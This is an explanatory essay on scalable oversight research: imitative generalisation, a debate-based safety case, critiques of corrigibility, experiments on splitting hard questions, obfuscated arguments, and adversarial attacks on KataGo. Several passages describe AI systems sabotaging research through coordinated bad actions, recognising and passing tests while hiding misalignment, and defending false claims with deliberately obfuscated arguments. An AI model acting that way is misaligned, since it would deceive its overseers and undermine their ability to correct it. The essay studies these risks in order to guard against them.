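People often generalise better than a model from the same examples because they reject explanations they find absurd. Imitative generalisation, which Christiano has also called "learning the prior", is an attempt to use this judgement. Developers search for an explanation, z, that people find plausible and would help them predict the answers in the existing data. People then use z to answer some of the new questions, and developers train a model on those answers.

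Let D be the existing data, made up of questions x and answers y. The search looks for the z with the highest value of:

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

P(z) is how likely people think z is before they see the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability they would give to answer y if they accepted z, and the sum covers every example in D.

A standard example uses photographs of dogs. Suppose that in the training photographs every husky is on snow and no other dog is, while in the new photographs some huskies are on grass. A neural network might learn that a dog is a husky if the bottom half of the picture is mostly white. People would find that rule silly and prefer the rule that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, even if they had never seen a husky.

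The numbers below are invented, and logarithms are to base 2, so the scores are in bits. The snow rule lets people predict each of 100 labels with 99% confidence. The description of the dog is vaguer, so their confidence is 95%.

| | "Mostly white below" | "Large, fluffy and wolf-like" |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility beforehand | One in a million: −20 | One in a hundred: −7 |
| Fit to 100 photographs | −1 | −7 |
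| Total | −21 | −14 |

The sensible rule is ahead by about 7 bits. People use it to label a random sample of the new photographs, including huskies on grass. A model learns to copy their labels and then labels the rest. Because the sample and the rest come from the same collection, there is no distribution shift.

But plausibility counts only once, while every extra photograph adds to the score for fit. With these numbers, the snow rule overtakes the sensible one at about 220 photographs. More data would make the result worse, unless the search also includes a rule such as "huskies are large, fluffy and wolf-like, and the ones in this collection were all photographed on snow". That rule fits as well as the snow rule, is much more plausible, and implies that people should ignore the background in other photographs. So the method needs a search good enough to find the best explanation, and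 people who would recognise it.

It also needs a sample of the new cases, so the developers can't run it in round three on financing schemes from round twenty. They can run it once those schemes begin to arrive. Because people supply the new labels, it helps when the model generalises worse than H but doesn't correct H's own bad judgements.

Most of what a large model knows can't be written in one sentence, as a description of a husky can. For translation, z might have to be a library of notes about French, or a neural network that people can't read directly. H would then need assistants to judge the plausibility of different parts of z and to find the parts that bear on a given sentence, so the method would again depend on amplification, and on tools that explain what a network has learned. A search through so many candidates would also favour any z that seems plausible, whether or not it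 is correct. Wen and colleagues found that training for approval had this effect on single answers, and a library has far more room for persuasive errors.

### A safety case that relies on continued training

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out how developers might defend the claim that continued training keeps a system safe. Most of the team worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer, and training rewards them according to the verdict of a human judge or a model that simulates one.

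Their imagined system does AI research in a datacentre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps twelve hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The safety case has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
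3. The error rate stays below a limit, ε, during use, because training continues.
4. A system with that error rate can't do unacceptable harm.

To support the third claim, developers use debates to evaluate every answer and action, and they retrain the model at short intervals. They then put the finished paper through several more debates, and it has to win all of them.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much damage as a competent, malicious system could manage. They ask how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research. Suppose it takes ten, and the system takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%. The system would average one bad action per run. If errors were independent, the chance of ten or more in one run would be about one in nine million. But a system that behaves perfectly in nine runs and takes ten bad actions in the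 tenth has the same average. Retraining during the tenth run would prevent the sabotage only if the debates caught the early bad actions.

Buhl and colleagues recognise that errors could be coordinated, which is one reason they want to reset the datacentre between runs. They also recognise that the system may become more capable with continued training and so need fewer bad actions to do harm. This is Armstrong's point that a familiar task can become dangerous when the assistant gains new powers.

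The judges' systematic mistakes are another weakness, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts to secure. They exclude questions that involve value judgements, partly because they expect people to be less biased about technical ones. This is sensible for a first attempt, but it leaves out Dai's player and much of transit policy. They also need evidence that the debaters haven't avoided certain strategies to stop training from reinforcing them, and nobody knows how to get that evidence reliably.

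They don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques, and they say claims 3 and 4 both fail when a few errors could be catastrophic. One idea for extending the case is to train on the system's candidate actions before it carries out any of them.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases in general for concentrating on the moment of deployment, whereas safety engineers normally use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to most, because one of the sketch's main claims concerns continued training. But developers would have to keep revising their estimate of how many bad actions would be dangerous, and this would become harder as the system improved.

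### Whether the feedback runs out

All these methods need problems to become visible in time for someone to fix them. Jeremy Gillen argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) that the most important problems won't. He criticizes Christiano's picture of a roughly corrigible AI that helps its developers make it more corrigible, which Christiano compares to walking along the bottom of a ravine.

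Gillen compares developers to shipbuilders who can test only in a lake but have to promise that their ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builders soon find and fix the leaks and poor handling that show up in the lake. The remaining problems all come from differences between the lake and the ocean, so more lake tests won't reveal them, and the builders need a theory of waves and corrosion instead. The storm corresponds to the situation an AI system is in after it has run many research projects, improved itself and thought hard about its own goals. Gillen thinks nobody has a theory that connects today's tests to that situation.

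He considers the proposal to move through the change slowly, with testers attacking and retraining the system throughout. This might fail because a system more capable than its testers may realise that it would rather not be corrigible, and pass their tests because it recognises them. It might also fail when testers do see a problem, since adding training examples may remove the cause or only teach the system to hide it. Reading the system's written reasoning wouldn't reliably help, because the system may have no relevant thoughts until the change has happened.

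This is also a serious problem for Christiano's formula, which limits losses that show up in the training score. A system that behaves perfectly while it waits for an opportunity has no such losses, so it could stay within the limit until it acts, by which time the situation is no longer low-stakes.

A scenario that Westover and Khandelwal helped write, published on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a more gradual version. Developers use lie detectors to notice that an agent's growing memory keeps pushing it into misalignment, and they correct it each time. Each correction works slightly less well than the last, because the developers correct only the agents whose drift they can see, and the others remain. The scenario is fictional, but it illustrates how frequent retraining could select for problems that nobody can detect.

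One reader of Gillen's post asked why an AI couldn't notice a change in itself as it begins and report it while it still wants to help. Gillen accepted that this could happen, but thought that most such changes would be abrupt, as when a person realises that they don't endorse a habit. The reader answered that people often take years to change a habit and tend to lose religious faith in stages. Gillen agreed that loss of faith was a decent comparison. He likened the developers to a pastor who tries to catch doubts early, and said this sometimes works. But he expected an AI that could modify itself to change faster than a person.

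Another reader asked why anyone should assume that the AI's underlying motives are wrong. Gillen replied that many different motives would pass the same tests, so training is unlikely to produce exactly the intended one. How likely that is depends on which motives training favours. Counting the possible motives can't settle this, and experiments on how models generalise are more relevant. Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* that it is fairly easy to predict whether an overseer would object to being misled, and that a system should get better at this as it becomes more capable. But a system that predicts the objection may not care about it.

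*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) asks how anyone could find out whether such a basin exists, and how sure developers would need to be before relying on it. Gillen estimates that the iterative approach is "near guaranteed to fail". He reached this estimate by imagining hidden flaws that would pass every available test, and he admits that this exercise could lead someone to invent many implausible flaws. Such high confidence seems unwarranted, since he also says that nobody has a good theory of what happens outside the conditions that were tested.

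The shipbuilding comparison also partly supports the other side. One reader pointed out that engineers damage a bolt's paint, leave the bolt in warm seawater for about a month, and then test its strength, rather than waiting ten years to see whether it rusts. Developers might likewise find ways to speed up the changes they worry about, under conditions where a failure would do little harm. But the engineers can trust their test because they already know that rust is the danger and that warmth speeds it up.

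## Evidence on answering hard questions through small ones

People can already test part of Christiano's case for splitting questions by giving a hard problem to a group whose members couldn't solve it alone in the time available, and letting each member see only a little of it. Researchers have run versions of this test since 2018. The underlying dispute is whether a group can work out something that none of its members has time to understand.

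### What a crowd of beginners could discover

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked Christiano to imagine copies of a clever person who knows only arithmetic. Each copy works for one day, which is long enough to learn some algebra, and then stops. Yudkowsky didn't see how these copies could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on fairly advanced calculus. He knew of no metaphor that would let someone without calculus use the method in a design, the way thinking of acceleration lets a beginner grasp a second derivative. He thought people without calculus would be very unlikely to come up with such a metaphor themselves.

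The copies could still do it if each followed a simple rule, like a component in a computer. Yudkowsky compared this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, where a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese by following written instructions. The room can produce a dinner order in Chinese, but the person inside can't make it an order for the food they like. Similarly, good people who operate a machine that none of them understands can't make it good, and even if they are allowed to refuse a step, they don't know which steps to refuse.

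Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He thought trouble comes from particular kinds of optimisation, and he hoped to combine weak agents without introducing those kinds. He accepted that amplification can't do better than letting one person think for as long as they like. But he expected that people working for only a short time each would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter.

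Yudkowsky wasn't convinced about "eventually". He described a network that plays Go a little better the longer it runs. Developers could train a second network to play immediately as well as the first does after 100 steps, and then repeat the process. But if the original network stops improving, so does the whole series, and without the results of real games nobody would notice.

In a separate discussion, another researcher compared the members of HCH to alchemists who spend most of their lives reading their predecessors' notes, and argued that a scientist who needs a week to catch up and has only a week to live will discover nothing. Christiano answered that no single member needs to hold all the knowledge. One member can know condition A and another condition B, while a third reasons about "the theory that satisfies both" without having read either. He claimed that a group can divide among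 its members anything people can write down formally, including calculus, and that intuition is then only a faster way to reach the conclusions formal reasoning would reach.

This answer works well for textbook calculus, where the rules for finding a derivative are mechanical, but less well for inventing calculus, because the inventor has to pick the few useful steps out of an enormous number of valid ones. Christiano suggested that a group could replace a flash of insight with a search through many random proposals. He granted that this method depends entirely on how securely the group can check the proposals, since a wide search may also turn up bad ones that the checkers mistake for good ones.

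Christiano hoped that experiments could resolve the disagreement. He wanted to find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and then try them.

### Puzzles with known pieces

Christiano and colleagues made a first attempt in 2018 with toy puzzles. In one, the model is given a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and must predict where an item will be after up to 63 shuffles. The hand-written program that stands in for H splits "Where is item 7 after 40 shuffles?" into two questions about 20 shuffles, the second starting from the item's position after the first 20. Further splitting reduces each question to single shuffles, which the program can look up.

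The training data changed as the assistant improved, so the model that predicts H's decisions kept receiving replies unlike those it had learned from. The researchers therefore collected decisions from H and updated the predictor throughout training. They also generated training answers from an average of the assistant's recent versions, which seemed to make training more stable than using the latest one. They made the puzzles larger only when the assistant matched at least 85% of its training answers. This gradual start isn't specific to amplification, since a model trained on correct answers needs it too.

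The researchers also had to make sure that every subquestion came up reasonably often in training. If they had picked the number of shuffles evenly between 2 and 63, only about 3% of the questions would have involved two or three shuffles, although every longer question depends on short ones. So they gave equal weight to the ranges 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63, which raised the share of the shortest questions to 20%.

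Across the five puzzles, the predictor needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification took somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computing per question, but the assistant solved the puzzles almost as well as it did with ordinary training.

This shows that a model can learn a skill without anyone scoring its final answers, and that learning how to split a problem can take far fewer examples than learning to solve it. But only the replies and the size of the puzzles changed. A question about 63 shuffles is the same kind of question as one about two, but a financing scheme from round twenty may be a new kind. Christiano and colleagues say that their experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

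### Ten minutes per programmer

The research organisation Ought tried this with people, in early trials that it described as exploratory and not aimed at providing substantial evidence (Ought, 2018). *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) reports on one of these trials, in which 103 programmers tried to solve mathematical puzzles by writing code. Each person had ten minutes with a puzzle, then handed their notes and code to someone who had never seen the puzzle.

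The programmers started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. One of them working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per puzzle, and so might have solved quite a few in the same time. Goldhaber and Evans don't draw a strong conclusion, because the players were inexperienced and many puzzles got only a few turns. Goldhaber later said it was unclear whether the puzzles, the teams or the software were to blame.

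The longest chain had 41 players, and a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end. Finding it required understanding both the puzzle and the program, which nobody could do in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. The same person made good progress on another puzzle, where an earlier player had left a clear request for a fast test for prime numbers, which any programmer can write without knowing what it is for.

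That is Christiano's idea working as intended, but someone had to see that the puzzle called for such a test. The relay was probably a harsher test than HCH would be, because it passed one growing problem along a line, while members of HCH answer separate questions in a tree.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* considers a remedy for mistakes like the bug, which can go unnoticed when every member acts sensibly but nobody sees the whole. Members could turn the record of the group's work into an object and ask other members to inspect it. But they would have to inspect it in pieces too, and a group that could do this well might already be good enough at hard problems not to need the inspection.

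### Film reviews and whole books

In 2019 Ought moved from splitting up tasks to splitting up the job of checking an expert's work. Ought (2020) tested this on reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim using smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert picked quotations to rebut the argument. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

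There were 49 such cases, 24 of them for true claims, and 2,722 judgements. The table's no-evidence column shows how people did when they saw only the claim.

| | No evidence | Quotations only | Smaller claims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all verdicts that were correct | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| Share of true claims accepted | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Share of accepted claims that were true | 100% (2 of 2) | 82% | 91% |

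Splitting seems to have helped, but these figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the passing marks after seeing the data, and separately for each column. Under another setting, the fullest version's accuracy fell to 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Ought says the results don't show whether adding the smaller claims made a real difference.

One of the errors was a false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The reviewer described them in the supporting quotations as "rich kids" and "brats", which made the claim seem right, but the rest of the review shows that one of them is a college graduate. The clues were scattered through the review, so no short quotation could correct the false impression. Someone who judges a proposal by forty words of it can be misled in the same way.

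Another claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The smaller claims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. Together they seem to prove the larger claim, but they don't show that the reviewer was excited because of the politics. The judges missed this gap, and the rebutting expert couldn't point it out, because a quotation can't show that the reviewer didn't say something.

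Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied splitting to much longer texts in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. People could train it by judging one small step at a time, without reading the book. Other people who had read the book rated the results out of 7. About 5% of the summaries averaged 6, roughly what a human-written summary gets, and about 15% averaged 5. The summaries often read like lists of events. A passage can look unimportant until a later chapter reveals why it matters, and the model had to choose what to keep before reaching that chapter.

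### One false step in a million

These mistakes were accidents, but the most serious evidence against splitting comes from experiments in which somebody was trying to hide a mistake. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes work from 2020 in which two people debated physics problems in front of a judge who knew little physics. To qualify, judges had to get full marks in a short test of critical reasoning and answer at least one easy physics question incorrectly. They therefore resembled an H with good general judgement who meets an unfamiliar subject.

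Barnes and Christiano fixed several loopholes in debate. They introduced a structured format when debaters gave vague answers. When a debater changed what their words meant partway through, Barnes and Christiano let the opponent question that debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. They had no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither debater can find.

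They give a simple illustration with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that somebody made by multiplying two large primes and that nobody is known to have factored. A dishonest debater wants to show that it has no prime factors other than itself. Fast tests prove that this is false, but they don't reveal the factors. The debate might go as follows:

1. The dishonest debater divides the possible sizes of the smaller factor into two ranges that seem equally likely to contain it, and claims that neither does.
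2. The honest debater knows that one of the claims is false but not which. Anyone who always knew could factor the number.
3. The dishonest debater splits each range again. After twenty rounds there are 1,048,576 ranges, each with its own claim that the factor isn't there.
4. A judge who checks 1,000 of these claims has about one chance in a thousand of finding the false one.

An argument can reach a wrong conclusion even though nearly every step is true and every step looks fine. Saying "there must be a mistake somewhere" doesn't help the honest debater much, because the dishonest one can say the same about a long, correct proof.

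Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would fool anyone for long, since a judge can learn to distrust arguments that amount to an enormous search. But the same trick works with ordinary statements. Suppose a contractor's assistant has to defend the false claim F, that a tunnel will open on time. It picks a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, such as "the ground is firm all the way", and argues for two things:

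A, and A ⇒ F

In logic, A ⇒ F means "if A is true, then F is true", and it is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of A and A ⇒ F is false. It is A if the ground is soft and A ⇒ F if the ground is firm. The assistant can split each statement again in the same way. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ statements, one of which is false, and nobody in the debate knows which one.

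As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an argument like this for every physics problem they were studying, and it would look no different from an honest one. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. They partly wrote out two, each of which had more than 20 steps and was still mostly unfinished. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

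Earlier theory suggested that debate could establish answers whose full justification was far too long for anyone to read. But the theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always know where the mistake in an argument was. Without that assumption, Barnes and Christiano think people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or able to survive a few flaws. They believe many important decisions have no such argument. An expert can rightly feel 90% sure because of long experience, yet be unable to justify that confidence in steps a layperson can check. The translator who can't use her French one word at a time has the same difficulty.

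Amplification has the same problem, even though it has no opponent. According to a reply under the post, the equivalent is a way of splitting a question that includes subquestions the model can't answer. The resulting tree can look just like a sound one unless somebody unpacks all of it. So it isn't enough for each question to be familiar, because the model may be unable to answer even one as familiar as "Is the ground firm here?"

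### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a partial remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, supports an answer by splitting it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give a probability for each claim and doesn't have to find a false one. The prover then picks an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

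In the RSA case, the estimator could say that each range has about a one in a million chance of containing the factor. The prover can't show that any estimate is unfair, because the prover doesn't know where the factor is either. Since the small chances of error add up to about one, the argument gives little support to its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that under certain conditions an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as the opponent.

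The main condition is that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its steps don't change the verdict. A cost estimate reached by three independent methods is probably stable. A proof that depends on every one of a million steps being right is not stable, and may lose even if it is correct.

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. Another researcher found this surprising, since it meant the only remaining problem was that true answers could fail to win, not that false ones could win. Barnes said she had always seen it that way. Anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then they also lose the true answers that have no simpler support.

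This is progress on safety, because a system that returns "not proven" is much better than one that approves the tunnel. Whether it is useful depends on how often hard questions have stable arguments, which the theorem can't establish. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

### Language models as the workers

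Recent experiments use language models instead of people, which makes much larger groups possible. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues had a model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, this takes 1,048,575 moves. Each move used a separate call to the model, which was given little more than the current position and the rule for choosing the next move. The system repeated each call until one answer was a set number of votes ahead, and it made every move correctly.

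A model that got one move in a thousand wrong would have practically no chance of finishing the puzzle without voting. If an answer needs a lead of three votes, and errors are independent, the chance of choosing a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle to about 0.1%.

This largely answers the worry that small errors must ruin a very deep computation, at least where errors are random. Voting doesn't help where the workers share a weakness. If the model got some position wrong 60% of the time, voting would raise the error rate there to 77%. This is Christiano's distinction between random failures and attacks. The researchers also gave the model the rule for the puzzle, so it never had to work out what the steps were.

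In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab let the model decide how to break up a long text. Their system stores the text outside the model, which writes short programs to search it, cut it up and send pieces to further model calls. This resembles Christiano's meta-execution, in which members pass around labels for texts they haven't read. The recursive system handled inputs up to about a hundred times longer than the model could normally take in. On a test that asked about pairs of entries in a long list, GPT-5 alone scored close to zero and the recursive version scored about 58 out of 100.

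That is better evidence than the Towers of Hanoi that a system can find its own way to split a task. But splitting up a text is easier than splitting up a problem like the invention of calculus, because the pieces are already on the page. Each call also went to a model that had learned mathematics, law and French from vast amounts of human writing. So the result shows that a long task can be divided among calls to a knowledgeable model, which Yudkowsky never denied. It provides little evidence about whether a small core of simple questions would be enough.

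The experiments differ a lot in how much of the hard part they left to the group:

| Experiment | Who worked out the pieces? | How did the researchers check the answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Toy puzzles, 2018 | The designers, beforehand | By computing them exactly |
| Programming relay, 2018 | The players, as they went | Against the puzzle website |
| Film reviews, 2020 | An expert who had read the whole review | Against the expert's own judgement |
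| Physics debates, 2020 | The debaters, as they went | Against known answers, a few of them ambiguous |
| Book summaries, 2021 | The designers, by a fixed procedure | With ratings from people who had read the book |
| Towers of Hanoi, 2025 | The designers, beforehand | Against the rules of the puzzle |
| Recursive language models, 2025 | The model, as it went | Against known answers |

The clearest successes are the toy puzzles and the Towers of Hanoi, where the designers knew beforehand how to break up the problem and could check every answer exactly. People who had to break up the problem themselves mostly struggled. The recursive language models are the exception, but their text was already in pieces and their workers were models that had already learned a great deal.

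### A result that would settle it

Barnes thinks that most experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Researchers often test whether a method beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, which requires many examples and therefore inexpensive, shallow ones. She would prefer to use fewer, harder questions, have well-trained judges engage with them deeply, and require the method to get the right answer almost every time.

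In one proposed test, two debaters argue over whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. They can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking every step won't expose the lie. The honest debater has to explain why one proof would be the natural choice, and that kind of expert intuition seems hardest to break into smaller parts.

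Testing the universal core would require a further experiment. Researchers could fix a list of simple question types before anyone chose the problems, and use workers who knew little beyond how to answer them. They would then give the group increasingly hard problems from several fields, have someone plant false steps, and count how often the group needed a type of question that wasn't on the list. If the count levelled off while the answers stayed reliable, Christiano would have strong evidence for a small core. If every new field required additions, the list would just be a large body of specialist knowledge broken into small pieces.

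A failure would be harder to interpret. According to one observer, Ought's researchers ran experiments whose success would support a case for safety but whose failure would not refute the idea. The film-review cases had about four steps each, while Christiano imagines trees with billions of steps, so he could always attribute a failure to the group being too small. To rule that out, researchers would have to choose problems that one member of the group could solve in a few months, then keep enlarging the group until it stopped improving.

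## Evidence on how learned behaviour carries over to unfamiliar questions

Even if every question in the tree splits into small ones that H can answer well, the learned copy still has to answer them as H would, including those unlike any example it was trained on. It may give wrong answers, or it may stop cooperating. Christiano mainly hopes to rule out the loss of cooperation. Researchers know much more about wrong answers, which they have studied most closely in a board game.

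### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself. It trains in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero, which Cotra compared to amplification and distillation. In both programs, a network learns to predict the moves that a search selects.

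Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. With 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, the new program won 97% of games against KataGo at a setting they judged much stronger than the best human players. Human amateurs could beat the new program. It beat KataGo by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

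A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone. In ordinary play, the human gets the extra stones. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone advantage, and that many experts had expected him to struggle to win even once. The versions and settings differed, but KataGo's strength in ordinary play is clearly a poor predictor of how it does against someone who has found its blind spot.

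More search made KataGo lose less often, but it still lost most games. The attacker won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search, 82% when KataGo used a million steps of search per move, and 72% at ten million steps, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Search plays the role here that the group of assistants plays in amplification, so a larger group does catch some of its members' mistakes. But the network that rates the ring as safe also guides the search.

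### What happened after each repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of its practice games started from positions that contained rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version at a light search setting. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same version at a much heavier search setting, still using a ring but in a slightly different way.

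In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested how much such repairs could fix. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had been trained on more rings. They also put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of adversarial training, and built a Go program with a different type of network in case the original design caused the weakness.

| Program | Defence | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
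|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Some practice on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More practice on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | More again, with examples from the latest attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Tseng and colleagues' KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Tseng and colleagues' new program | Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

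Every defended program in the table lost a large share of its games once somebody trained an attacker against it. The rows involve different attackers, so they don't measure how quickly the defences improved. All of these attacks used rings, which amateurs easily learn to handle. People find the variations subtle and no harder to deal with, but training on one variation gave the programs little protection against the next.

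The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker started afresh against the nine-round version, using under 5% of the computing that had gone into training its target. It won 81% of games at 512 steps of search but only 4% at 4,096. Each version also usually lost only a few games in a hundred to the attacks it had practised against. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist known ones. If the same ratio held for an amplified system, the half of training that Christiano would devote to safety checks might be far too little.

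In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about the research, KataGo's developer wrote that the network handles rings badly because they are rare in self-play, which gives it too little data to learn about them. It learns a great deal about fights between large groups, but not enough of this carries over to groups that form a ring. There are also an enormous number of possible rings, which can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, or in a race with other groups. An attacker who finds one that works has no reason to look for others, so each repair removes only a few of the many weaknesses.

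Another attack on the December 2023 version of KataGo, which needed no ring, won 91% of games at 512 steps of search. KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from taking a stone back. The rule almost never matters, and the shape of stones involved is fairly common and usually harmless. The developer found that the network's raw predictions stayed the same when the rule changed. A model that had read thousands of transit contracts with a harmless cancellation clause might similarly miss the one contract where the order of two dates makes the clause ruinous.

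The whole blunder takes two or three moves, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects the rings. This suggests a rough rule that amplification can repair mistakes that cause trouble within a few steps, because a group that looks ahead will probably notice them. It is less likely to repair a bad thirty-year contract, because nobody in the tree will still be working on the contract when the trouble starts.

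### How closely Go resembles amplification

KataGo was playing to win throughout, so all of these are failures of competence. Its opponent was also trained specifically to defeat it, whereas members of a tree mostly receive questions from colleagues who want a good answer.

FAR.AI, the research group behind the Go attacks, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that a system trained on a helper's scores gains by finding whatever fools the helper. In imitation-based amplification, the system instead has an incentive to avoid questions that its copies would answer badly. FAR.AI therefore rated the risk as medium for imitation-based amplification and high for debate and RLHF, but stressed that these ratings were subjective. It also warned that a model may have unusually good information about its own weaknesses, and that a single bad subquestion could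 "infect" the rest of the tree.

This is a fair reason to expect fewer attacks from inside the tree, but it is weaker for the version with reinforcement learning, which Christiano mostly had in mind. It also doesn't address the contractor who keeps rewording a proposal.

Another difference is that KataGo learned from its own games, whereas the learned copy would learn from people. Learning from people may not help much either. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players and tested both on 24 games from the original attack, supplied by Wang and colleagues. The "attack probability" was 70% for the network with the traditional design and 24% for a hybrid design that is better at combining information from distant parts of the board.

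The hybrid is an improvement, but nobody in this experiment trained a new attacker against it, and Tseng and colleagues had already shown that old attacks are a poor test of a new defence. The 70% is more relevant to amplification. People deal with rings easily once they know about them, but this network didn't learn to do so from a million examples of how strong players play, presumably because the players seldom had to. A learned copy of H could likewise lack some of H's good sense because ordinary questions never required it.

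### Familiar answers to unfamiliar text

Language models are trained on a far wider range of examples than KataGo, but researchers found a similar pattern in them. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so anyone who knows the rule can decode nonsense as accurately as a proverb. McCoy and colleagues (2023) found in *Embers of Autoregression* that GPT-4 decoded such messages correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely piece of text, but only 13% when it was unlikely. Some of its wrong answers were well-known sayings, such as "We are what we repeatedly do."

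The rule was the same in both cases, so GPT-4 was evidently relying partly on what people usually write. In the transit tree, the corresponding mistake would be to read an unusual financing scheme as the ordinary loan it resembles. The summary would be fluent, and the member who received it would have no obvious reason to open the original.

Breaking the task into steps helps. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested GPT-4 on decoding single words with every possible letter shift. GPT-4 got none right for most shifts when it answered directly, but its average accuracy rose to 32% when it wrote out its reasoning letter by letter. Each step, shifting one letter, is a very familiar question, so this is a small example of Christiano's reply working.

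It also shows how accurate the small steps have to be. If a model gets each letter right 85% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a seven-letter word right only 0.85⁷ = 32% of the time. These results are now out of date as a measure of what models can do.

### Learning from weaker teachers and easier questions

Other experiments ask more directly whether a model can go beyond its training examples. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small model label the examples on which a much larger model then trained. The small model stood in for a person who supervises a system more capable than they are. The researchers measured success by the share of the possible improvement that the larger model, or student, achieved:

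share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the student gets 70% after learning from the teacher but would have got 80% with correct labels, the share of the gap recovered is one half. A student that copied all of the teacher's mistakes would recover none of it.

A GPT-4-level student trained by a GPT-2-level teacher recovered close to 80% of the performance gap on ordinary language tasks when the training also encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. It usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task in the study closest to a value judgement.

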